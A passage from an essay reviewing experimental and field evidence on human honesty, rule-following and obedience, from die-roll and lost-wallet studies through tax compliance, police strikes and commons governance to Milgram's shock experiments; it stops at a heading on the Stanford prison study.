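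Nobody can tell whether a particular student lied, but the average shows roughly how much students lied as a group. If everybody is honest, students earn 2.5 units on average, and if everybody claims a five, they earn 5. If everybody reports the better of their two rolls, which is a lie but still uses a number they saw, they earn about 3.47. Most national averages were far closer to 3.5 than to 5. Many people seem willing to lie a little for money, but not as much as they could.

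Students claimed more in countries where an index for 2003 showed more corruption, tax evasion and political fraud. They were too young in 2003 to have caused any of that, so Gächter and Schulz suggest that living among rule-breakers may weaken honesty. Some other difference between the countries could still explain both the rule-breaking and the students' higher claims.

Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi, who devised the task, showed how to estimate the share of honest people. About 16.7 per cent of players should roll a six, which earns nothing, but in their experiment only about 6.4 per cent reported one. If honest people are as likely as anyone else to roll a six, then about 6.4/16.7, or 39 per cent, were fully honest. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi also estimated that about a fifth lied as much as they could. Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond (2019) combined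 90 experiments of this type, with more than 44,000 people, and found that on average people passed up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

### Lost wallets

In *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues tested people who, unlike students in booths, did not know they were being studied. A research assistant took a wallet to a bank, museum, post office, hotel, police station or similar place, handed it to an employee, said he had found it in the street, and left. The wallet was a transparent card case holding a key, a shopping list and business cards with the owner's email address. Some wallets also contained money worth about $13. The team handed in 17,303 wallets in 355 cities in 40 countries and waited to see who would write to the owner.

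Employees reported 40 per cent of the wallets without money and 51 per cent of those with money. They reported wallets with money more often in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also used wallets containing about $94. The reporting rate in those countries rose from 46 per cent with no money to 61 per cent with the smaller sum and 72 per cent with the larger one.

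Purely selfish employees would have reported the fuller wallets less often, since those were more worth keeping. Fear of punishment didn't seem to explain the pattern either, because security cameras, bystanders and the strictness of American lost-property laws made no meaningful difference to it. When the team collected some of the reported wallets, more than 98 per cent of the money was still there, so the employees weren't emptying them first.

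To separate concern for the owner from other motives, Cohn and colleagues left the key out of some wallets. A key is useful only to its owner, and people who found a wallet were 9.2 percentage points more likely to send an email about it if it contained one. In a separate survey, people said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing the more money it held. In the builder example, the pain of a bad conscience was fixed at £900. These results suggest that for modest sums the pain grows with the size of the theft, sometimes faster than the temptation does.

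Only a minority foresaw that people would report wallets with money more often than wallets without it. On average, 299 non-experts predicted that Americans would report 73 per cent of the wallets without money and 55 per cent of those with $94. Only 18 per cent of them foresaw a rise. Among 279 academic economists, 29 per cent did, but their average prediction was still a slight fall.

Reporting rates ranged from 14 per cent in China to 76 per cent in the highest-ranked country, and Chinese researchers objected to the measure. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in China and went back for the wallets. Employees had emailed only 27.4 per cent of the owners, but the team recovered 77.8 per cent of the wallets, according to *Team sets record straight on Chinese citizens' honesty* (Yan, 2023), a report in the state-owned newspaper China Daily. Yang and colleagues argued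 that people in collectivist cultures tend to keep a lost wallet safe until the owner comes for it, while people in individualist cultures tend to contact the owner.

Three members of the original team, Tannenbaum, Maréchal and Cohn, replied in *Additional Details for “A Closer Look at Civic Honesty in Collectivist Cultures”* that the evidence for the cultural explanation came from a statistical mistake. They explained that everyone in a city had the same collectivism score, and the analysis also included a separate term for each city, so it couldn't separate the effect of collectivism from differences between cities. Changing which city served as the point of comparison could turn the effect of collectivism from positive to negative. They tried 4,400 corrected versions and found no significant effect in any of them. They also noted that money was missing from 13 per cent of the recovered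 wallets whose finders hadn't emailed and 5 per cent of those whose finders had, though that difference could be due to chance.

This criticism damages the explanation, but most of the wallets were still there. An employee who doesn't email may have put the wallet in a drawer rather than stolen it. Hung, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized studies in China...*, give another reason to distrust the ranking. They handed in 660 wallets without money in Shanghai and Beijing, with a code that let the finder reach the owner through WeChat, China's most widely used messaging app. Finders reported 59.3 per cent of them. In the original study, the rate for Chinese wallets without money was 7 per cent, but Hung and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures directly because the designs differed in several ways.

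In an online experiment, Yang and colleagues also found that Chinese participants were more likely to suspect a scam when a wallet held no money than when it held a lot. If people elsewhere feel the same way, fuller wallets may have been reported more often partly because they aroused less suspicion, and not only because of conscience. FORRT lists the study as the only replication of the original, with a mixed result. The Chinese evidence makes the country ranking doubtful, but it also makes people in general look more honest than the emails suggested, since the emails missed everyone who kept a wallet safe without contacting its owner.

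### How many people are selfish?

For *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018) surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries about altruism, trust, and their readiness to return favours and punish unfairness. Countries differed substantially, but people within a country differed even more. Every society seems to have a mixture of more and less selfish people, which national averages can hide. Respondents could claim to be generous without giving anything up, although Falk and colleagues had chosen the questions by checking them against people's behaviour in experiments.

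The public goods game gives an idea of how many people are selfish and how many cooperate when others do. Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr (2001) asked players how much they would contribute to a shared pool for each average contribution by the others. About half would give more if the others gave more, and about 30 per cent would give nothing regardless of what the others gave. Christian Thöni and Stefan Volk (2018) pooled later studies with more than 7,000 players and found that the two groups made up roughly 60 and 20 per cent.

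Some of these reciprocators may just be confused. Maxwell Burton-Chellew and Stuart West (2013) had people put money into what they described as a black box, which paid some back according to a formula. The players didn't know other people were involved, but they contributed about as much as players in the ordinary game. Later, with Claire El Mouden, they told people they were playing against computers, and many still gave more when the computers gave more. Since nobody can be kind to a computer, these players had probably misunderstood how to make money. The share of true reciprocators could therefore be well below 60 per cent. But confusion doesn't explain much of the rest of the evidence. A dictator can hardly misunderstand that the money she gives away is gone, and the employees with the wallets weren't playing a game.

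Reciprocators also act on what they expect of others, and those expectations can be wrong. According to the University of Oxford's *World Happiness Report 2025*, lost wallets are returned about twice as often as people expect. Someone who would do her share if others did theirs may hold back because she is too pessimistic about them.

Allowing for all this, a reasonable guess is that between a fifth and a third of people behave selfishly when small sums are at stake and nobody can punish them. Perhaps half do their part as long as others do, and fewer than one in ten are generous regardless. The chain of five officials stopped deterring the builder once more than about 28 per cent of them were corrupt, which is within the estimated range for selfish people. But many people who would keep £10 from a stranger would be ashamed to sell a verdict.

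Larger sums do change some behaviour. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, Steffen Andersen and colleagues (2011) ran the game in poor villages in India with stakes of up to 1,600 hours' wages. Proposers offered smaller shares, and almost nobody rejected them. People who will give up £3 to punish an unfair offer may not give up most of a year's pay to do it. This matters if a society relies on them to punish the powerful.

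None of the games involves physical harm. The worst a dictator can do is leave a stranger no richer than he was that morning. Someone might keep the whole £10 and never hurt anyone, or split it equally and still take part in a massacre if his neighbours or commanders expected it.

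## How much of social order rests on norms rather than on police and courts?

Strangers mostly need each other to keep rules, not to give money away. People often keep a rule without seeing any point in it at the time, like a driver who waits at a red light on an empty road. Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) turned this situation into an experiment in *Why people follow rules*.

### An empty road

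Researchers ran four sets of experiments with 14,034 people, most of them Americans who do small paid tasks online. In the basic version, a participant moves a circle across a screen to a red light and then on to a finish line. She starts with 20 units of money, worth a dollar in all, and loses one unit every second. The light turns green after 12 seconds. She reads in the instructions that she will earn most by going as fast as she can, and that the rule is to wait for green. She is anonymous and alone, she faces no penalty for going early, and her choice affects nobody else.

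Seventy per cent of people waited at the traffic light, though a purely selfish participant wouldn't have. The share was 58 per cent when the experimenters first checked that participants understood what waiting would cost. When a grey area and a cross replaced the traffic light, 60 per cent waited, so people weren't just repeating a habit from the road. On average, participants gave up 48 per cent of what they could have earned, compared with the 28 per cent that people give away in dictator games.

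Some waited because of what they thought others expected. Nine in ten people who judged the task from outside thought most others would consider going early inappropriate. Gächter and colleagues therefore asked further participants what they would do at several levels of compliance, from almost nobody else keeping the rule to almost everyone. They asked a separate group what they would do if the same shares of others disapproved of breaking it. About 23 per cent, the clearest cases of intrinsic norm-following, would wait regardless. Around 30 per cent would wait only once enough others kept the rule or disapproved of breaking it, and roughly a third would never wait.

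Seeing others break a rule makes people more likely to break it themselves. Among people who saw six others jump the light, 55 per cent waited, compared with 77 per cent of those who saw nobody. Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues (2025) also found this effect in *Group Identity and Peer Effects in Rule‐Following*.

In a later version, going early cancelled a one-dollar donation to the Red Cross, and the share who waited rose from 55 to 61 per cent. Adding a 10 per cent chance of losing all one's earnings made almost no difference. It shouldn't have changed a selfish player's choice, since going early still paid more on average. A 90 per cent chance raised the share to 78 per cent. The share who waited with no victim and no penalty was therefore about seven-tenths of the share who waited when the chance of punishment was 90 per cent.

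Waiting cost participants only about half a dollar, and the person who stated the rule was also paying them, so many may have waited to oblige the experimenter. Gächter and colleagues accept this, but reply that a rule is a demand and that they wanted to measure whether people obey demands. That reply seems fair, but it means they weren't measuring kindness. They also point out that people obey rules that require atrocities.

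### Taxes and parking tickets

People seem less scrupulous about taxes. The US tax authority, the IRS (2024), projects that Americans voluntarily paid 85 per cent of the federal tax they owed for 2022 on time, with the remaining $696 billion paid late or not at all. These are the latest official figures because the IRS has delayed its update for 2023. The 85 per cent includes tax that employers deduct from wages before paying workers, so not all of it was voluntary in the ordinary sense.

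The breakdown by type of income is more informative about honesty than the total. Taxpayers declare wages, which employers report to the IRS, with 99 per cent accuracy, according to Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*. People misreport about 55 per cent of income that others report little or none of, such as income from some farms, rentals and one-person businesses. Such income accounts for 47 per cent of the income tax that individuals underreport, according to CRFB's *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022*.

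Henrik Kleven and colleagues (2011) found the same contrast in Denmark, where people trust each other more than almost anywhere. In their experiment, described in *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, the tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of a representative sample of over 40,000 taxpayers. Evasion was close to zero for income that a third party had reported, such as wages, which most Danes therefore have little choice but to report honestly. It was substantial for income that only the taxpayer knew about. The following year, letters threatening an audit led people to declare more of that income but made no difference to the income reported by third parties.

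Still, these people are more honest than a purely selfish taxpayer would be. An American who hides $1,000 of tax and gets caught must pay it plus a 75 per cent penalty for civil fraud. If we ignore the small risk of prison, he gains on average from hiding it as long as his chance of getting caught is below 57 per cent (1,000/1,750). The IRS audits well under one in a hundred individual returns. A selfish taxpayer should therefore hide nearly all the income that nobody else reports, yet Americans declare about 45 cents of each dollar of it.

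Conscience may explain part of that. But a shopkeeper who declared no income would invite an audit, many people overestimate the risk, and some of the money passes through a bank, which leaves a record. Honest mistakes also account for some of the missing 55 cents. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026), a report by the US government's auditors, puts wilful tax fraud at $116 billion to $304 billion a year, or about 2 to 6 per cent of tax owed. According to Reilly's *Tax fraud could cost US more than $300 billion annually, GAO finds*, the head of the IRS objected that the auditors had defined fraud too broadly.

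On the whole, tax is good evidence that law can work without conscience. A worker and his employer could agree to declare half his wages and share the saving, but an employer with hundreds of workers would have to trust every one of them not to report him, perhaps after a quarrel or for a reward. This risk protects against fraud even if nobody in the firm is honest, as long as the tax office acts on reports.

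Until late 2002, diplomatic immunity let United Nations officials in New York ignore parking fines. In *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, Fisman and Miguel (2007) counted more than 150,000 tickets that diplomats left unpaid in about five years. The most common offence typically involved blocking a driveway or business entrance. After late 2002, diplomats faced considerable enforcement.

When New York couldn't penalize diplomats for unpaid parking tickets, the number they left unpaid varied widely by country, a difference the city's enforcement can't explain. Kuwait's diplomats averaged 249 unpaid tickets each per year and Egypt's 141, while those from the Scandinavian countries, Canada and Japan had none. Diplomats from countries that surveys rate as more corrupt tended to leave more tickets unpaid, even after Fisman and Miguel controlled for income, region and government pay. They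 conclude that officials bring norms with them from home. The correlation is loose, since Kuwait doesn't rank as especially corrupt, and some diplomats with few unpaid tickets may have feared their own foreign ministries more than the New York police.

Then the city began removing the diplomatic plates from cars with several unpaid tickets, and violations fell by about 98 per cent. Fisman and Miguel judge that enforcement had a larger effect than cultural differences. They also found that while the immunity lasted, diplomats committed more violations the longer they stayed in New York. The increase was especially large for diplomats from less corrupt countries, whose norms against illegal parking seem to have weakened over time.

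But the same immunity protected diplomats from prosecution for theft and assault, and they committed far fewer than 150,000 of those crimes. This is partly because they had little need to steal and the host country could expel them. It is also plausible that most of them saw blocking a driveway as minor misbehavior but thought hitting its owner would be wrong.

### When the police stop work

In February 2017, relatives of the military police who patrol the streets in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo blocked the gates of the police barracks. The officers themselves couldn't legally strike. Patrols largely stopped for about three weeks. Looters emptied shops, schools closed and buses stopped running. About 200 people were killed, roughly three times the usual number for such a period, even though the army arrived within days.

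Montreal was without its police for about sixteen hours in October 1969. In that time, robbers held up several banks, looters broke into about a hundred shops, taxi drivers attacked a rival limousine company's garage, and two people died. The violence was unexpected in a country as rich and peaceful as Canada.

Other police strikes led to much less disorder. Finland's police stopped work for more than two weeks in 1976 without any dramatic rise in crime. Erdwin Pfuhl's *Police Strikes and Conventional Crime* (1983) examined strikes lasting 3 to 30 days in eleven American cities and found no systematic effect on reported robbery, burglary or theft. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because people report fewer crimes when the police are on strike, and supervisors or state police often filled in.

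Espírito Santo had about four million inhabitants. If each of the 200 killings had involved five different killers, that would be 1,000 people, or one inhabitant in 4,000. Some of the killings were probably gang feuds, and investigators suspected police officers of committing others. Hardly anyone else used those three weeks to settle a personal score. But a small minority of killers and looters was enough to keep everyone else off the streets.

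Police forces are small, typically a few officers per thousand inhabitants, so they can keep order only when few people offend at the same time. Suppose a town's police can make 100 arrests a week. If 100 people steal that week, the police can catch them all, but if 1,000 do, they can catch only one in ten. A selfish person who would lose ten times as much from an arrest as he gains from a theft has no reason to steal when there are 100 thieves. When there are 1,000, he would break even on average, and any more thieves would make stealing worthwhile. Both situations can persist, because a high risk of arrest deters most people from stealing, while widespread theft keeps that risk low.

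A population of selfish people could therefore stay orderly with ordinary policing, as long as everyone expected everyone else to behave, but that order would be fragile. A rumour, a power cut or a strike could convince people that others were about to loot, and then each would do best to loot too. People who wouldn't loot even then limit how far the looting can spread. The rule-following experiments suggest that many would join in after seeing enough others do it, but a fair number would not.

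None of these strikes removed the law entirely. Courts and prisons remained, neighbours could still recognize looters, and people knew the police would return. After a 2014 police strike in the Brazilian state of Pernambuco, some residents of Abreu e Lima returned what they had taken from shops, perhaps out of shame or perhaps because they realized that videos could identify them.

### Businessmen, ranchers and diamond dealers

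Businesses often do without the law even when working courts are available. Stewart Macaulay (1963), in *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers in Wisconsin and found that many companies paid little attention to contracts. Buyers and sellers exchanged printed forms with conflicting terms. One manufacturer checked its orders and found that in most of them the two sides had never agreed on terms, so they probably had no binding contract. If something went wrong, the two sides settled it by telephone. People who quoted clauses or threatened to sue could expect to lose the customer.

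The businessmen Macaulay studied firmly believed that a firm should keep its commitments and stand behind its product. They also had selfish reasons to follow both norms, because they wanted repeat orders and other firms would hear about a cheat. Where those reasons were missing, they turned to the law. For example, a manufacturer that ended a dealer's franchise had no future business with him to lose, and such cases often led to lawsuits.

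Robert Ellickson studied what happens in Shasta County, California, when cattle wander onto a neighbour's land. The county had open range, where a rancher generally didn't have to pay for the damage, and closed range, where he did. Ellickson reports in *Order without Law* (1991) that neighbours hardly used these rules and often had them wrong, although economists had expected neighbours to bargain based on them. People throughout the county thought a good neighbour looks after his animals and makes up for what they trample, usually with a favour. Offering money could seem rude. Neighbours kept a rough mental account of who owed whom and put up with small imbalances.

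Someone who ignored his cattle's trespasses faced gossip first and then threats, and a few people would drive the animal somewhere inconvenient or even kill it. People rarely sued for money, and they disapproved of it. A selfish rancher would respond to most of this, since he would have to live beside these neighbours for decades and need their help when his own fence fell down. He would behave differently towards a holidaymaker he would never see again.

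Diamonds are small, valuable and hard to trace, so they attract thieves. In *Opting Out of the Legal System*, Lisa Bernstein (1992) describes how members of the New York Diamond Dealers Club still sold to each other on a handshake and a Yiddish phrase wishing luck and blessing. They agreed to take disputes to the club's arbitrators instead of the courts. If a dealer didn't pay what the arbitrators awarded, the club could post his picture and notify diamond exchanges around the world. Many dealers were also Orthodox Jews, who could lose standing in their religious community as well as in the trade.

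The threat of exclusion could keep a dealer without a conscience honest, up to a point. Suppose membership earns him $100,000 a year more than his next best job, and he discounts future income by 5 per cent a year. At 45, with twenty years of work ahead, his membership is worth about $1.25 million to him, so he'll return a borrowed parcel of stones only if it is worth less than that. At 62, with three years left, his limit is about $270,000, and he may disappear with a parcel he would have returned at 45.

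Family firms reduce this problem because a father who cheats ruins his son's name too, but this deters him only if he cares about his son. Exclusion also requires the other dealers to turn away an outcast who offers them a bargain. If they are all selfish, they will refuse only if someone would find out and punish them in turn. An honest dealer might refuse because he would feel ashamed of the deal.

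The diamond dealers Bernstein studied still had legal backing, since a New York court would enforce their club's arbitration awards. The club's arbitrators knew far more about diamonds than the judges they replaced.

### Shared pastures and fishing grounds

Elinor Ostrom asked a similar question about shared resources that people can ruin by taking too much. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described farmers and fishers who had managed such resources themselves, some for centuries. Economists had often assumed that only private ownership or government control could protect these resources.

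The Swiss village of Törbel and the fishers of Alanya in Turkey managed shared resources without relying on people's kindness or on nearby police. In Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the shared alpine pasture than he could feed through the winter. Neighbours could easily check this by looking in his barn, and the official who imposed the fines kept half of them. At Alanya, fishers drew lots for their fishing sites and moved along one site each day, so everybody got a turn at the best ones. The fisher whose turn it was would be there at dawn and would find any intruder.

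From cases like these, Ostrom derived eight conditions that lasting arrangements tended to meet:

- Everybody knows who may use the resource and where its boundaries are.
- The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more also contribute more.
- Most of the people who live under the rules can help to change them.
- The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious offences.
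- Users have a cheap, local way to settle disputes.
- The government doesn't challenge their right to organize.
- Large systems consist of smaller ones that manage their own affairs.

Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás (2010) reviewed 91 later studies and found good support for these conditions, though they suggested making some more precise.

Most of the list concerns who can see and punish whom, which would matter to selfish users as much as to good ones. The small penalties are harder to explain that way. Ostrom noticed that fines were often a fraction of what a farmer could gain by stealing water in a dry season, so a selfish farmer would steal the water and pay the fine. She thought the fine worked more as a reminder. Most users were willing to keep the rules if others did, and seeing an offender pay something assured them that they weren't the only ones obeying. Fear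 of losing the neighbours' help probably contributed too.

The threat of exclusion accounts for much of the cooperation in these cases. It would restrain even someone with no conscience, provided they needed the group, expected to stay in it and could not take its property by force. Conscience adds most when one of those conditions fails or when nobody is watching. It can restrain people in the last deal before retirement, in dealings with a passing stranger, or on a dry night when nobody else is at the canal. It may also explain why people bother to gossip, monitor and refuse a bargain when they could leave all that to others.

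### When a fine becomes a price

So far we have added the effects of norms and penalties together. The builder's conscience, for example, provided most of the deterrence against leaving out insulation, and a small expected fine provided the rest. This assumes that his conscience stays the same when the inspectors arrive.

*A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, reports a twenty-week study of ten day-care centres in Haifa. From the fifth week, six of the centres fined parents 10 shekels, about $3 at the time, whenever they came more than ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing. Late arrivals at the six centres rose to about twice their earlier level. The centres dropped the fine in the seventeenth week, but parents went on coming late.

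The usual explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and that the fine turned her time into something they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also considered the possibility that parents hadn't known what the centre would do if they were often late, and then learned that the worst penalty was 10 shekels. This explanation doesn't depend on guilt, because selfish parents would react the same way. A much larger fine would presumably have brought everyone in on time.

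Suppose that regular inspections make the builder think of insulation as a matter between him and the inspectorate, and that his conscience now counts for £800 instead of £900. The fine is £5,000, so if inspectors find 3 per cent of bad walls, his expected fine is £150. Conscience and expected fine now total £950, which is less than the £1,000 he saves. Finding 3 per cent would have been more than enough to deter him before, but the inspectors now have to find more than 4 per cent.

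Juan-Camilo Cardenas, John Stranlund and Cleve Willis (2000) ran an experimental game with villagers in Colombia who depended on local forests. Each villager chose how much firewood to take from a shared forest. Without regulation, they took less than would have been best for each of them alone. Under a government-style limit, enforced by a small chance of inspection and a modest fine, they cut back at first but then behaved more selfishly than they had without it. Villagers who could talk to each other instead of being regulated did better.

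*Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (2012), a review by Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polanía-Reyes, covers 50 such experiments. In most of them, the combined effect of incentives and good motives differed from the sum of their separate effects, usually because the incentive weakened the motive. People may take the incentive as a sign that the person offering it distrusts them or wants to exploit them. They may also come to see the situation as a purchase, or resent being controlled. After the Boston fire department ended unlimited sick leave in 2001 and began docking the pay of firefighters who took more than 15 days, ten times as many called in sick over Christmas and New Year as the year before.

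Crowding out is common, but the traffic-light experiments suggest it isn't inevitable. When Gächter and colleagues introduced penalties, a larger share of people would wait regardless of what others did or thought. The weak penalty barely changed overall compliance, but it didn't reduce it. People had little reason to take offence at the penalty, because the rule was explicit from the beginning and the penalty protected a charity.

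### When law strengthens a norm

Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld (2006) compared mild fines that players in a public goods game had voted for with the same fines imposed by the experimenters. The fines were too small to deter a selfish player, yet they raised contributions substantially when players had chosen them and did little when imposed. This could be partly because groups that vote for a fine already contain more cooperative people. Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman (2010) addressed this by having a computer override some votes at random in a similar game, and people still cooperated more when the same rule came from their own vote.

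Ireland began charging 15 cents for plastic shopping bags in 2002, and shoppers' use of them fell by about 90 percent. The charge was tiny compared with a week's grocery bill. The government had campaigned against litter beforehand, and carrying a plastic bag soon became slightly embarrassing. Shoppers seem to have learned from the charge that others disapproved of plastic bags, while people in Haifa learned from theirs what they could get away with.

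Law enforcement can also depend on norms. Daron Acemoglu and Matthew Jackson's *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (2017) presents a model in which the authorities rely partly on citizens to report offenders. People who break a law themselves don't report others, because they would risk an investigation of their own conduct. If the legislature passes a law far stricter than current behaviour, most people break it, few report others, and even serious offenders escape. If the law is only slightly stricter than current behaviour, most people obey it and remain willing to report the rest, so the legislature can tighten it later. The people in this model don't need a conscience to report offenders, but they do need some reason to, and the authorities need to respond.

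The same difficulty affects whole constitutions. Argentina's constitution of 1853 followed the American one closely, with separate branches, a federal system and a supreme court, but soldiers overthrew the government six times between 1930 and 1976. Daniel Berkowitz, Katharina Pistor and Jean-François Richard (2003) compared legal systems in 49 countries and found that how a country had received foreign law mattered more than whose law it was. Courts and officials worked better where people had adapted the law to local conditions or already knew its principles. Elsewhere, citizens had little use for the new rules, and judges and lawyers had little experience applying them.

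In 1970 Italy set up new regional governments with nearly identical powers and structures. *Making Democracy Work* (1993), by Robert Putnam, Robert Leonardi and Raffaella Nanetti, followed them for two decades and reported that the governments of Emilia-Romagna and other northern regions passed budgets on time, ran clinics and answered letters, while many southern ones did these things badly. Performance correlated more closely with what the book calls "civic community", measured by such things as club membership, newspaper reading and referendum turnout, than with wealth. Critics replied that the national government and earlier rulers had governed the south in ways that damaged trust, so bad government may have caused the weak norms as well as resulting from them.

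A society can lack norms even when its members have consciences. In Weingast's model, a constitution holds when each group of citizens expects the others to resist a violation, and a newly copied constitution gives them no experience on which to base that expectation. An honest judge who thinks every other judge takes orders from the government may take them too, though he might have ruled against the government in a country where his colleagues did.

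Borrowed institutions sometimes succeed. American officials drafted most of Japan's constitution in about a week in February 1946, during the American occupation, and it has lasted for nearly eighty years. The Japanese parliament debated and revised the draft, and many of the judges and civil servants who had to apply it already had years of experience running courts and ministries.

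## How easily do authority and circumstance override conscience?

The habit of obeying rules, such as waiting at a red light on an empty road, is useful as long as whoever sets the rules is decent, but it might also make a person obey a cruel order. In 1961 and 1962, Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, tested how far people would go in hurting a stranger because someone in charge told them to.

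### Milgram's shock machine

A man volunteers for a memory study and is paid $4.50. He meets an actor posing as a second volunteer, and they draw lots. The draw is rigged so that the volunteer always becomes the "teacher" and the actor the "learner". The experimenter straps the learner into a chair in the next room and seats the teacher at a machine with 30 switches, running from 15 to 450 volts. The teacher feels a sample shock of 45 volts. He then tests the learner on word pairs, and for each wrong answer he must press the next higher switch.

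*Stanley Milgram’s Obedience Studies* (Russell, 2024) describes the version of the experiment that Milgram used as the model for most of the others. The learner gets no shocks, but the teacher hears him protest. The learner mentions a mild heart condition at the start. At 150 volts he says his heart is bothering him, at 300 he refuses to answer any more, and after 345 he falls silent. The experimenter tells the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer. If the teacher hesitates, the experimenter has four replies ready, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on."

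Twenty-six of the 40 participants, or 65 per cent, went on to 450 volts. Psychiatrists who read a description of the procedure had expected about one person in 800 to do so.

Milgram ran many variations, with 20 or 40 people in each. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, assembled the results, including these:

| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else presses the switch while the participant reads the words | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
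| Learner shouts from the next room | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Learner sits in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Teacher holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Experimenter leaves and can only be telephoned | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to continue | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Teacher chooses the voltage himself | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

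When teachers could choose the voltage, 39 out of 40 stopped short of the maximum, even though the victim was a stranger strapped to a chair and they had no penalty to fear. That is good evidence of a moral baseline. Empathy also grew stronger as the victim came closer, much as one would expect.

Milgram's best-known obedience rate, 65 per cent, is near the top of the range. Across the 21 comparable versions of his experiment, Haslam and colleagues found that 43.6 per cent of participants gave the maximum shock, so most stopped before the end. Russell shows from Milgram's papers that Milgram adjusted the procedure in pilot studies to get as much obedience as he could. Milgram also never published the version in which the person supposedly being shocked was the participant's friend or relative. His experimenter did not always keep to the four scripted replies, and pressed one woman 26 times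 to continue.

Selfishness is a poor explanation for the obedience. The experimenter paid participants before the first question, so a purely selfish teacher could have taken the money and gone home. Participants seem to have stayed because they had agreed to help, and because most people learn as children not to walk out on a polite person who is relying on them. If so, norm-following overrode empathy, and both are part of the baseline of shared human values.

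### Later versions, and people who doubted the shocks

No ethics committee would now approve Milgram's full experiment. Jerry Burger noticed that 79 per cent of Milgram's participants who went past 150 volts, where the learner first cries out, continued to the end. In 2009 he repeated the experiment only up to that point. The Psychologist reports that 70 per cent were willing to go further, compared with 82.5 per cent in the 1960s. If 79 per cent of those willing to go further had continued to the end, as in Milgram's experiment, they would have made up about 55 per cent of Burger's participants.

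Doliński, Grzyb and colleagues tested 80 people in Poland for *Would You Deliver an Electric Shock in 2015*, and 90 per cent went to the maximum, according to PsyBlog's *The Most Controversial Psych Study Is Repeated*. This result is less bad than it first looks, because the maximum was the tenth switch, not the thirtieth, and most of what makes people stop happens after that. In a later study from the same laboratory, *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025), some participants taught the learner the words before testing him. Of these, 31 out of 40 pressed all ten switches, compared with 36 out of 40 who only tested him, a difference that could be due to chance.

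A more serious doubt is whether participants thought they were hurting anybody. Milgram reported that 80 per cent had believed the shocks were "fully" or "probably" real. In *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2019) describe an unpublished analysis by his assistant, which showed that in 18 of 23 variations, people who fully believed they were causing pain gave weaker shocks on average than the rest. Perry and colleagues also reanalysed 656 questionnaires and found that believers were two and a half times as likely to defy the experimenter, according to Dolan (2019) in *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments cast doubt on his claims*.

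Laura Niemi, Edouard Machery and John Doris reach the opposite conclusion in Scientific American's *Milgram’s Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*. They found that obedient and disobedient participants reported very similar levels of belief that the shocks were real, and they ask why people would sweat and tremble over shocks they knew to be fake. Part of the disagreement may be about who counts as a believer. Milgram included people with some doubts, while Perry and colleagues separated them from those who had none. Someone who has just pressed the last switch also has a strong reason to say he never believed the shocks were real.

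Russell's better reply is that doubt isn't much of an excuse. The learner was behind a wall, so no teacher could be sure whether the shocks were real. A teacher who thought they were probably fake, and went on, was still risking another man's life. One participant who suspected a trick refused anyway, because he wasn't prepared to take the chance. So it is safer to read the 65 per cent as the share who would run a serious risk of harming a stranger at an expert's request than as the share who would knowingly torture him, which is probably smaller.

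### Blind obedience or a good cause?

Milgram thought his participants had entered an "agentic state", in which a person sees himself as the instrument of somebody else's wishes and no longer feels responsible. Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam (not the Nick Haslam of *Meta-Milgram*) disagree. They argue that people continued because they believed in science and saw the experimenter as its representative, which they call engaged followership. They point out that only the last of the four replies is plainly an order, and that people who heard it refused. "The experiment requires that you continue" appeals to a shared project, and it worked much better.

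Grzyb and Dolinski defend Milgram by arguing that the order may have failed because it contradicted an earlier promise that people could leave. They also cite an experiment presented as a commercial marketing test, in which people obeyed just as much as they did for science. But they acknowledge one finding against Milgram, that fully obedient participants blamed the experimenter only slightly more than they blamed themselves.

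Recordings of the sessions cause trouble for both sides. David Kaposi and David Sumeghy listened to 136 of them and checked whether teachers did everything the memory test required for each shock, such as reading out the correct answer. Petrova (2026), in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram’s obedience experiments*, reports that obedient participants broke the procedure in 48.4 per cent of shocks, and people who later quit did so in 30.6 per cent. Often the obedient ones read the next question aloud over the learner's screams, so he could not have heard it. Somebody devoted to science would hardly run a memory test like that, and somebody obeying blindly would have followed the instructions. (Part of the gap may arise because the quitters missed the later stages, when everybody made more mistakes.)

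A third explanation is that people dreaded confrontation. In versions where they could stop without openly defying the experimenter, an average of 11 per cent finished, compared with 55 per cent when they had to defy him. The explanation also fits what Milgram saw when the experimenter left the room. Several teachers gave weaker shocks than he had asked for and assured him by telephone that they were following instructions.

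These explanations are compatible, and different people in the same position probably obeyed for different reasons. But the explanations suggest different remedies. If people obey because refusing is awkward, giving them an easy way out would save many victims, but it would do little to stop people who believe in what they are doing.

### The Stanford prison

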